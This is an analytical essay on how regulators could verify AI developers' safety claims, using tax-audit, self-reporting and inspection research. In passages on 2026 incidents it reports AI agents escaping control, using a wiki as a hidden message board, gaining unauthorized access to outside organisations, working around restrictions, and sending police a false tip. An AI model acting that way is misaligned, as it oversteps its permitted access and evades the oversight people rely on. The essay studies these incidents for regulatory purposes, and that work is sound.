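For most incidents, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer finds out. A company that monitors its models closely will therefore have to report sooner and more often than one that hardly monitors them, which may never have to report at all. California's Attorney General describes such a case in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Few of those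 episodes could have met California's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

### What the EU can demand, and what it asked first

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, get access to the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until then. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

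Under the act, these powers escalate. The Commission can ask for documents and further information, either directly or after an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt a request. If the information is insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so (*Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). It can then ask a provider to reduce a risk or, in the last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fines also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers and refusals of access (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

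California has nothing so specific. Its Attorney General can issue subpoenas and served one on OpenAI in September 2026, but the state alleges in its lawsuit that it received little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A European provider that answered a formal request this way could be fined for the answer alone.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name them. It described the letters as a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations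 (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions the European Commission sent to AI developers. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. If a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a second demand, and a fine can follow.

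These are sensible questions for a regulator learning about an industry, but most ask companies to describe their own practices, so the answers are more self-reporting. Only the question about outside evaluators points the regulator directly to people who could contradict the company.

The choice of recipients is more debatable. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the request to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen cites a report that most letters went to firms without such informal contact, and notes that the Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI and Anthropic received one. Skipping cooperative firms saves time, but the fines for misleading answers apply only to formal requests. A company that misleads the Commission informally therefore takes less legal risk, so a strategic developer would prefer informal talks to a letter.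 Sending every provider the same short formal questionnaire would remove that advantage and add little work for honest developers.

Similar reasoning applies to the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. In its guidance, the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and warns other companies to expect more requests for information and access, as the law firm Skadden (2025) reports. The Commission also treats adherence to the code as relevant when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must report the measures they have taken and may have to compare them point by point with the code. The Commission has also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they do not carry out every commitment immediately after signing.

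The extra questions for non-signatories make sense, because the Commission knows less about how they comply. But a signature is weak evidence of honesty. A strategic developer gives up little by signing, and when Meta refused to sign in July 2025, it publicly cited legal uncertainty, as an honest objector would. A better reason to trust a developer is a record of statements that proved true when someone checked them.

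According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, before its enforcement powers began. That is enough people to read every declaration closely but to examine only a few companies, so outside evidence that takes little staff time to gather is very valuable.

### The Danish tax experiment

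The best measurement of what such evidence achieves comes from Denmark. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues worked with the Danish tax agency on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half without warning and left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves, some announcing a certain audit and others a 50% chance of one.

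Employers, banks and other third parties in Denmark report most kinds of income directly to the tax agency. The auditors found that people had hidden well under 1% of that income, but around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reports, such as the profits of a small business. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 2%.

Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that nobody else could see. Neither affected how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, because they were already declaring almost all of it.

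The researchers found that personal characteristics such as age, sex and marital status explained very little of the cheating. Whether a person had income that no one else reported explained far more, so the gap between wage earners and the self-employed is probably not just a difference in honesty. The 40% figure is probably too low, because auditors cannot trace all cash payments.

In the example of the twelve developers, four audits a year give a violator a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $250 million. If an outside record exposed half of all skipped tests at every developer each year, the chance would be 50% before any audit, and a penalty just over $100 million would be enough. Adding the four audits would raise the chance to 60% and lower the necessary penalty to $83 million.

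### What could serve as a wage slip for AI

A wage slip is good evidence because the employer sends it directly to the tax agency, bases it on its own records, and gains nothing by understating the figure, since wages lower its own tax bill. It also records the exact number the agency wants to check. No source of evidence about AI developers has all of these qualities.

Cloud companies come closest to being independent checkers. They know how much computing a customer bought and when, so they could show that a model had passed the legal threshold, or that training began months before the developer declared it. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them as record keepers and verifiers. Several leading developers run their own data centres, however, so they would be checking themselves. Sales records from chip makers would still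 show roughly how much hardware such a company owns, but not how the company used it.

Computing bills are also a poor guide to safety tests. Testing takes a tiny share of a large developer's computing, so halving the tests would not visibly change the total. A record of each job, with its time and model version, could show that the twelfth developer ran only half its tests. That record would be useful only if it reached someone outside the company as the jobs ran, before anyone had a motive to edit it.

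Customers see only the released model, but they can contradict a claim about how it behaves, for example by showing that a promised safeguard does not work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to report suspected violations. Many of these companies depend on their supplier and may prefer not to report it. They also cannot tell when a developer has skipped a test.

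Outside testing is the most direct check on what developers report about their models' abilities. If a testing body measures the same model for the same abilities, the regulator can compare the two sets of results. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September 2026 and is testing both. For such results to be as useful to a regulator as employers' wage reports are to the Danish tax authority, the tester has to send them directly to the regulator and receive the same version of the model that the developer releases. A tester that depends on the developer for its next contract also has a reason to favour the developer, whereas Danish employers have no such reason to favour their employees.

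Employees are another check on what a developer reports. An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage and split the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argued that such agreements fail in large firms because any one of many employees can reveal them. A developer that fakes its tests runs the same risk, although the group that knows may be small.

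Suppose five people at the twelfth developer know about the skipped tests, and each has a 10% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 41%, which is twice the chance of detection from four audits and enough by itself to deter cheating under a $300 million penalty. The calculation assumes the five decisions are independent, but colleagues influence one another, and a strategic developer will choose its testing team carefully.

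Some tips will also be mistaken. If the five people in the same position at each of the eleven honest developers each have a 1% chance a year of wrongly reporting a violation, then on average about one honest developer every two years will be the subject of a false tip. A developer named in a tip then has about a 43% chance of being guilty, compared with 8% for a developer picked at random. That is high enough to justify asking questions but far too low to justify a penalty.

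The law affects how many people speak up. SB 53 bans retaliation and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. But its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that the test servers stood idle has to rely on the state's general employment law. The EU has opened a confidential reporting tool for anyone who works with a provider of AI models, which is a better approach because people outside safety roles also notice problems.

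### Why confessing should cost less than being caught

The easiest way to get evidence of a violation is from the developer that committed it. If a developer discovers in March that its staff skipped half the tests on a model it released in January, it can still run them and withdraw the model if the results are bad. Whether it tells anyone depends on what happens to developers that report their own violations.

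Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the penalty should be for violators who confess. With the example's four audits and $300 million penalty, staying silent has an expected cost of $60 million, so a developer will keep quiet if confessing also costs $300 million but will do better to confess if it costs $55 million. The lower penalty still deters strategic developers, because a violation would gain them $50 million and carry an expected loss of at least $55 million whether or not they confess. The regulator saves the cost of investigating those who come forward, and risk-averse companies can pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full penalty.

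Letting developers confess without penalty would undo all this, because a strategic developer could skip its tests, win the customers, and then confess and keep its $50 million gain. The penalty for confessing therefore has to be more than the gain from the violation but less than the expected cost of staying silent, which here means between $50 million and $60 million.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a similar rule since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days of discovery and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the entire part of the fine that is based on the seriousness of the offence. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeat offenders, violations that did serious harm, and companies that report only after the government or someone else already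 knows of or suspects the violation.

The evidence on how well self-reporting works is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were typically minor, often paperwork. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance, and that regulators then inspected them less. Both findings can be true if self-reporting attracts mainly honest and careless firms. It still helps regulators by letting them spend more time on other firms, but a strategic polluter with a serious violation probably won't report it.

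American AI laws leave little room to offer developers a discount on penalties for confessing. If a developer has a 20% chance of being fined California's maximum of $1 million, its expected fine is $200,000, so confessing would have to cost less than that. The publicity will often cost more. If a scandal would lose a company $100 million in business, staying silent carries an expected loss of $20 million, while a public confession may make most of the $100 million loss certain. California's SB 53 helps by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but this also keeps the reports from customers and researchers. From 2027 the state will publish only an anonymous yearly summary.

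Anthropic's experience in 2026 tests how the world treats a company that comes forward. In July it disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations during testing. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported more cases, in which Claude acted without permission on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case, in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

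The criticism is fair, because the police should not have to learn months later that a machine has been writing to them. But a regulator should divide the two months into the time before Anthropic noticed and the time it then took to tell them. A long first period points to weak monitoring, which is a fault to correct. A long second period looks more like concealment, and the company would lose its discount under a rule like the American environmental one. A regulator should therefore require every incident report to give the dates of both periods.

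European officials have had the same difficulty. OpenAI confirmed publicly on 5 September 2026 that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when. The timing matters because the act requires reports "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

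Outsiders probably would not have connected that tip with Claude, and California's law probably did not require a report because no one was hurt. A competitor that had similar incidents but disclosed less would have avoided whatever losses Anthropic took by publishing it. If regulators and the press are harshest about the incidents that developers disclose themselves, developers will disclose fewer.

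### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. The complaint shows how much outsiders can check using only public documents.

Half of the dispute is about what the framework required. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, and Nolan reports that the company explained in the safety report accompanying the model that the safeguards are necessary when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. If the company had always read the framework that way, messages and minutes from before the release should show its staff applying that reading. If the condition was new, the safety report in effect amended the framework, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish such a change with a justification. An investigator with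 the internal documents could probably settle which is true in a week. The Midas Project added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before it releases a model, and a regulator could make that easy by giving rulings in advance, as tax agencies do.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, relying partly on the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks without help. Because there was no definitive measure of long-range autonomy, an outside test could have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. When a framework makes a safeguard depend on an ability nobody can measure, the developer can settle any doubt in its own favour.

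By early December 2026, the Attorney General had announced neither a penalty nor a clearance over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), but that suit concerns the escaped agents. Its title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53, so California's first large case against a frontier developer rests on laws much older than its AI act.

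The Midas Project had meanwhile found a violation that is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirement. In it, the company committed to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for OpenAI's next three major releases, up to GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complies. It explained that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new framework describes how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, which had caused the summer's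 incidents.

A clerk could check this complaint without access to OpenAI's servers, by reading the framework and looking for twelve numbers in the three safety reports. The clerk could not check a promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate" this way. The Carnegie paper lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, and this comparison is a strong argument for requiring commitments that outsiders can see have been met.

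## Random audits

A regulator that can examine four of its twelve developers each year could choose them by suspicion, by rota or by lottery. A lottery is better than the other methods at keeping every developer at risk of examination and at measuring cheating among companies nobody suspected. Tax agencies use random audits mostly to measure cheating, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has done so on and off since 1962.

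### Auditing every line

The IRS's first scheme, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, drew a random sample of tax returns, and auditors examined every line of each, whether or not anything looked wrong. The IRS usually ran a round for individual taxpayers every three years, and a round took more than four and a half years from planning to final analysis, as Stathis told Congress in *Tax Compliance* (1995). She was testifying for Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office.

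Random audits fell on some honest taxpayers, but the results spared many others a needless ordinary audit. The IRS used them to build formulas that scored every return for the likelihood of an error, then audited the returns with the highest scores. Between 1969 and 1992, the share of audits that ended with no change in the tax owed fell from over 46% to about 15%, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996).

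The IRS also found problems it had not been looking for, such as the wrongly claimed dependants it noticed in the samples for 1979 and 1982. Congress then required a Social Security number for most dependants, and the IRS estimated that taxpayers claimed 7 million fewer dependants on their 1987 returns than a year earlier. An agency that follows only tips and suspicious returns can easily miss an error that looks normal on each return.

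The program ended when the IRS tried to expand it. For 1994 returns it planned to audit 153,000 individuals, small corporations and partnerships. It put the direct cost at $559 million, or about $3,650 a return, and expected to lose another $1.5 billion in revenue because its auditors would have less time for ordinary cases. The sample covered only a tenth of one percent of the taxpayers concerned, but each taxpayer selected would have had to produce records for every line of the return. Members of Congress, taxpayer groups and paid tax preparers objected, and the IRS was short of money. On 23 October 1995 it postponed the audits indefinitely and never carried them out.

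GAO had argued that the burden was small compared with the benefits, and it warned that the formulas would become outdated without new data. Later figures fit that warning. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports that the share of audits that ended with no change rose from about 19% for returns filed in 1994 to 24% for 1998 returns.

### The lighter program

The replacement, the National Research Program, started with returns for 2001. The IRS drew about 49,000 individual returns, and examiners first checked them against records the agency already had access to, such as earlier returns, reports from employers and banks, property records and child-custody data. They would contact the taxpayer only about lines they could not verify that way. The IRS planned to accept about 8,000 returns without any contact, settle 9,000 by letter and examine 30,000 face to face. It also planned traditional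 line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns to find out what the new method missed.

In practice, examiners accepted only about 3,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer and met about 41,000 taxpayers in person, so most of the relief came from shorter audits. The IRS expected the program to spare at least 15,000 accurate taxpayers an audit each year. At that rate, it would take about three years to spare as many people as it had sampled.

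The IRS's sample has since shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2015, and to about 4,000 in most years after that, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS attributed the decline to falling resources. It now uses machine learning to choose the returns. It draws 1,500 at random from groups formed partly to learn about new kinds of error, and every return has some chance of being drawn. It picks the other 2,500 because the software predicts a large change in tax.

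In its latest report, *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), the IRS estimated that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of that year's taxes voluntarily and on time, about 15% of what they owed, and that $606 billion would never be collected. Of the $696 billion, $539 billion was tax understated on returns filed on time. The projections rely on random audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which show how much misreporting depends on who else reports the income.

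| Type of income | Share misreported | Tax lost per year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, which employers report and tax at source | 1% | $7 billion |
| Income that others report in full, such as interest and pensions | 6% | $15 billion |
| Income that others report in part, such as capital gains | 15% | $43 billion |
| Income that hardly anyone else reports, such as the profits of sole traders | 55% | $126 billion |

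The pattern matches the Danish experiment, but the totals are much less certain than they look. Auditors found only $145 billion a year of the tax lost to individual underreporting, and the IRS raised the figure to $278 billion to allow for what they had missed. To make this adjustment, the IRS compares examiners who handled similar returns and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in every case. The result is too low if all examiners miss the same kind of underreporting, and too high if the strictest ones see errors that aren't there.

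The audits also count honest mistakes along with cheating. About 65% of sole traders understated their income, by about $13,500 on average, but 7.5% overstated it, which few people do on purpose. The IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate errors from honest ones. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) put deliberate fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. That estimate includes some losses outside the tax gap, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the gap, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from careless and confused taxpayers.

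The measurements are also old. The 2022 projections assume that people still misreport income at the rates auditors found for 2014 to 2016, so they cannot show whether cheating has since risen or fallen. The next update was due in the fall of 2025, but the 2022 figure was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Johnson, who used to run the agency's research on the subject, argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that delaying the update makes it harder to judge recent cuts in IRS staff.

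### Whether random inspections change behavior

A random sample of 4,000 tax returns gives an American taxpayer less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being selected, which is too small to deter anyone. Evidence on whether random inspections change behavior has to come from programs that inspect a larger share of those they cover.

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that the inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

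In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Because the draws were random, some municipalities were chosen more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2018) compared places that had already been audited with places facing their first audit. Earlier audits reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against those involved 20% more likely. Using a model of politicians' choices, the paper attributed most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

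Both studies measure what happens to places after a visit. They provide much less evidence about how firms behave when they know a visit might come, which is the effect a regulator of twelve developers most needs. The Danish letters that threatened taxpayers with an audit come closer to testing this, and they raised declared income. The two lotteries also worked in settings where violations are common and easy to count. An AI regulator may go years without a countable accident, so it would have to judge its inspections by the faults they find. The Brazilian result depended on legal consequences, which is discouraging for American states, whose fines are small.

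### Why a clean result from four audits proves little

Four audits a year have a one in three chance of selecting a lone violator among the twelve developers and, at the 60% detection rate, a one in five chance of catching it. If the regulator starts the year believing there is a 50% chance that one developer is cheating, and four audits find nothing, it should lower its estimate only to 44%. Three clean years in a row would lower it to 34%, assuming any cheating continued throughout. Even if there were two violators and audits always detected cheating, four audits would select neither violator 42% of the time.

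Regulators should not present a year in which audits found no violations to legislators as proof that the industry is honest. The audits still deter strategic developers, because a developer's risk of being caught does not depend on how much the regulator learns about the others.

### Drawing lots over smaller things

A regulator can learn much more from random audits if it randomly selects claims, model releases, training runs or dates as well as companies. It can then check part of every developer's work each year.

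Suppose each developer's safety framework lists 20 controls, meaning specific safeguards such as a limit on who may copy a model's weights. Each year, the regulator randomly selects eight of the 20 to check at each developer, and an examiner has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in a control they check. The chance of finding a given fault in one year is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. If the fault persists and the regulator makes a new selection every year, the chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%.

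The method is much better at finding general neglect. If five of the 20 controls were faulty, the same eight checks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one in the first year.

Spot checks would also work on the twelfth developer. Suppose that company reported 40 tests but ran only 20. An examiner who picked five of the 40 at random and asked for the raw logs would have a 98% chance of picking at least one test that was never run. The company might have faked the missing logs. If the examiner had an independent 30% chance of spotting each fake, checking five logs would catch the company 56% of the time. If instead there were a 30% chance that all the fakes were detectable and a 70% chance that none were, it would catch the company 29% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 20% from four full audits, and high enough to deter the company under a $300 million penalty. If checking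 five logs cost $200,000 per developer, covering all twelve would cost $2.4 million, less than one full audit.

| What the regulator draws | What it can find | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and claims | Safeguards that don't exist or don't work | Risks the developer never promised to address |
| Model releases | Skipped or superficial tests of a particular model | Models used only inside the company |
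| Training runs | Internal models that nobody tested | Runs missing from the list |
| Dates | Safeguards that work only when an audit is near | Most lapses of a few days |

Auditing past dates keeps a developer from passing just by tidying up at the end of the year. The regulator picks, say, twelve days of the past year at random and asks for the monitoring logs and access records as they stood on each. If a safeguard was off for 30 days, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the twelve dates falls in that period. For a three-day lapse, the chance is only 9%, so a safeguard that must never fail needs continuous monitoring.

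A random audit can only cover cases on the list it is drawn from. The IRS draws its sample from filed tax returns, so it has to estimate what non-filers owe from other records. A regulator that samples from a developer's own list of training runs would miss any run the developer left out, so it should build the list from cloud companies' records instead.

Checking all 20 controls in rotation, with no repeats until every control has been examined, would find a lasting fault at least 80% of the time within three years, compared with 69% if the regulator drew afresh from all 20 each time. But a strategic developer could let a control lapse once it had passed, knowing that nobody would look at it again until the next cycle. The regulator could instead draw six of the eight controls from those it has not yet examined and two from those it has, so that any control could be checked at any time.

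### How much warning to give

Surprise matters most for evidence that a developer could change in a few days, such as the list of people with access to model weights or the settings of a monitoring system, but it matters little for logs that an outsider holds. For much of a developer's work, the regulator can announce the week of its visit but wait until it arrives to name the controls it has drawn. The company can then make sure the right engineers are there, but it has to keep all 20 controls in order. When it gives notice, the regulator should also order the company to preserve its records, so that deleting any is itself a violation.

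### Whether to publish the audit rate

A regulator can keep the date of a visit secret and still tell developers how likely one is. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models that choice for a related problem, checking whether AI companies have removed people's data from a trained model when asked. Thorough removal makes the trained model worse, so a company has a reason to do it halfheartedly, and any single test may miss this. In the paper's model, the auditor decides how many tests to run, pays for each and fines the company if it fails any of them. The auditor values thorough deletion as well as fines minus testing costs.

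The researchers compared an auditor that keeps its number of tests secret with one that announces it before the company acts. They proved that the auditor always does better by announcing. It could announce the number it would have chosen in secret and get the same outcome, so announcing cannot leave it worse off. An auditor acting in secret cannot influence the company through its choice, so it runs another test only if it expects that test to bring in more in fines than it costs.

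How announcing the testing rate affects compliance depends on what the auditor wants. If it cares mainly about revenue, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, companies delete less thoroughly, and it collects more in fines after costs. If it gives enough weight to compliance, it announces at least as many tests as it would have run in secret, and companies delete at least as thoroughly. "Cost-effective" therefore means better by the auditor's own standard, which may not mean less cheating. For an AI safety regulator that doesn't depend on fines for funding, the result favors publishing the rate. The evidence is mathematical, with simulations based on a small program that recognizes handwritten digits. In the model, the auditor always keeps its word, which a real regulator may not do.

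Keeping the audit rate secret can help when audits are rare and people overestimate how often they happen, as taxpayers may. But twelve developers with shared lawyers and a trade association would soon work out the actual rate.

If the regulator promises exactly four audits a year and finishes them by September, all twelve developers know they are safe until January. Promising "at least four" helps a little, but a monthly lottery works better. If each developer has a 3% chance of being audited every month, regardless of earlier audits, its chance over the year is about 31%, above the 28% that the example requires, and no month is safe. The drawback is that the number of audits, and so the budget, varies from year to year.

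### How deep to go

An auditor looking for a single fault can trade breadth for depth, or the reverse. If one of 20 controls is faulty, checking 16 with a 40% chance of noticing the fault gives the same 32% chance of finding it as checking eight with an 80% chance. But a superficial check may have almost no chance of catching a developer that fakes evidence, however many times the regulator repeats it. The IRS design is a sensible compromise, with light checks on most items and a full examination of a small random subset to measure how much the light checks miss.

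The regulator also needs to know its detection rate, because calculations of deterrence depend on it. The IRS method generally requires each examiner to audit 15 or more similar returns, which is impossible with twelve developers. Instead, two teams could independently examine the same controls. Suppose the first team finds six faults, the second finds five, and three faults are on both lists. The first team found three of the second team's five faults, so its detection rate is probably about 60%. If its six faults are 60% of the total, there are ten faults.

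This estimate will be too optimistic if both teams miss the same well-hidden faults, so the teams should have different skills. The IRS similarly had its specialists in wealthy taxpayers and its ordinary examiners review the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and GAO reports that they generally flagged different problems. IRS officials said they could not audit the same taxpayer twice to test their estimates. An AI law could avoid that difficulty by expressly allowing repeat examinations.

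### Proving the lottery was fair

In any two years, the example's lottery will on average pick one or two developers both times, and they will probably suspect that someone chose them deliberately. Brazil dealt with such suspicions by holding its draws in public. An AI regulator can address them by publishing a numbered list of developers and a rule for turning a random number into a selection, then applying the rule to a number that nobody involved controls, such as the result of the next national lottery. Anyone can then repeat the calculation.

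Surprise inspections need an extra step, because a public draw would reveal them in advance. Before the national lottery, the regulator picks a long secret number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. After the lottery, it combines the secret number with the winning numbers to choose which controls to inspect and when. Once the inspections are over, it reveals the secret number so that developers can check that it matches the fingerprint and produces the same selections. The regulator cannot steer the draw, because it fixes its number before the lottery, and developers cannot predict the selections without that number.

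The rules must also limit excuses for delay. If developers can postpone an audit because they are busy with a release, a strategic developer will always claim to be busy. The regulator could allow one delay of a few weeks and publish the reason, as long as the developer keeps all its records and does not release the model in question until the audit ends.

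## Targeted inspections

When a lottery decides which companies to audit, most audits go to companies that did nothing wrong. In the example, four random audits a year reach the lone violator only a third of the time. The regulator often has clues that could improve those odds, such as a customer's complaint or a safety report with a chapter missing. To use them, it has to decide how much weight to give each one, a problem that tax and food agencies have worked on for decades.

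### How the IRS scores a tax return

The IRS uses its random audits to build a formula called the discriminant function. Analysts first group returns by income and source of income. Within each group, they look for entries that are more common on returns that auditors corrected than on those they left alone. Each such entry adds points to a return's score. A computer scores every return filed, and an experienced examiner then reviews the high-scoring returns and discards those with an obvious innocent explanation.

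Suppose auditors examine 1,000 similar returns at random and find errors in 200. A very large travel deduction appears on 30% of the faulty returns and 10% of the accurate ones, or 60 faulty returns and 80 accurate ones. A return with that deduction therefore has a 43% chance of containing an error, compared with 20% for all the returns examined. A second clue of the same strength would raise the chance to 69%, but only if the two clues were independent. If the same disorganised people tend to show both, the second adds little, so analysts have to estimate the clues' weights together.

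A formula for choosing which tax returns to audit will fit the data used to build it, so a fair test uses randomly audited returns that the analysts left out. If the formula works, the returns it scores highest will contain many more errors than a random sample of the same size. The IRS doesn't publish its formula, and since 1981 US law has explicitly allowed it to keep its selection standards secret.

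Twelve developers are too few for this method, but their regulator can still apply the idea that a clue is useful only if violators show it more often than honest companies do.

### Meat plants and other food plants

American meat inspectors hardly need to choose which plants to inspect. Under a law that dates from 1906, a slaughterhouse may not operate without government inspectors, who examine every carcass, and an inspector visits each meat-processing plant at least once per shift. This takes thousands of inspectors for fewer than 7,000 plants. Even so, in 2024 ten people died of listeria from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia, where inspectors had recorded 69 violations over the previous year but nobody had acted on them forcefully enough.

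The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is responsible for nearly 80% of the food supply, has to prioritize its inspections. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires it to inspect high-risk domestic plants at least every three years and the rest at least every five. According to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, about 75,000 plants were subject to these rules at the end of fiscal 2023, and more than 17,000 of them were high-risk. The FDA classifies plants by the safety record of the food, the plant's own history of violations and recalls, and the quality of its precautions. This method needs no statistical model, so it is a more practical example for an AI regulator than the tax formula.

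The FDA has missed these targets every year since fiscal 2018. In 2019 it failed to visit about 7% of the high-risk plants that were due. That share rose to 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021. For the other plants, it reached nearly 74%. Officials blamed a government shutdown and then the pandemic, and were still working through the backlog in August 2024. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections the FDA counted were only attempts, in which the investigator found, for example, that the plant was not running that day or had gone out of business.

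The FDA did much worse abroad. It reads the law as requiring 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but it averaged 917 and never did more than 1,727. In a 2023 analysis, it estimated that the best number was 4,695. It didn't send that analysis to Congress or use it in planning, and GAO recommended that Congress consider ordering a new one.

The shortage of inspections is partly a shortage of investigators. In July 2024 the FDA had 432, nearly a quarter of whom could already retire, and it takes about two years to train a new one. Outbreaks also pull investigators away from routine inspections. An AI regulator will face the same pressure, because a public incident will seem more urgent than a scheduled inspection of a company with no record of problems. If the law sets a minimum number of routine inspections, it should also fund them separately from emergency work.

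### Forecasting which kitchens are dirty

Chicago has over 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses and about three dozen inspectors. In 2014 the city built a model to predict which businesses would have a critical violation, the kind most likely to make people ill. The model's inputs included past violations, the time since the last inspection, the weather, and nearby burglaries and rubbish complaints.

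To test the model, the city let its inspectors work as usual for two months, then calculated what would have happened if they had visited the same businesses in the order the model suggested. In the first half of the period, the inspectors found 55% of the critical violations. Following the model, they would have found 69%. They would also have reached each violation about a week earlier on average, which would have shortened customers' exposure to dirty kitchens without any increase in the number of visits.

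Chicago published its code and data, which let outsiders check the model. In 2019 Vinesh Kannan and colleagues examined its inputs and assumptions and recommended changes. In 2022 Shubham Singh and colleagues studied who benefited from it. One of the model's inputs was which group of inspectors would make the visit, because some inspectors record far more violations than others. The model's predictions therefore partly reflected how strict the inspector was, rather than the state of the kitchen. Inspectors work in particular areas, so some parts of the city gained more than others. Singh's team tried several ways of retraining the model and of rearranging the schedule, and got better results from rearranging the schedule.

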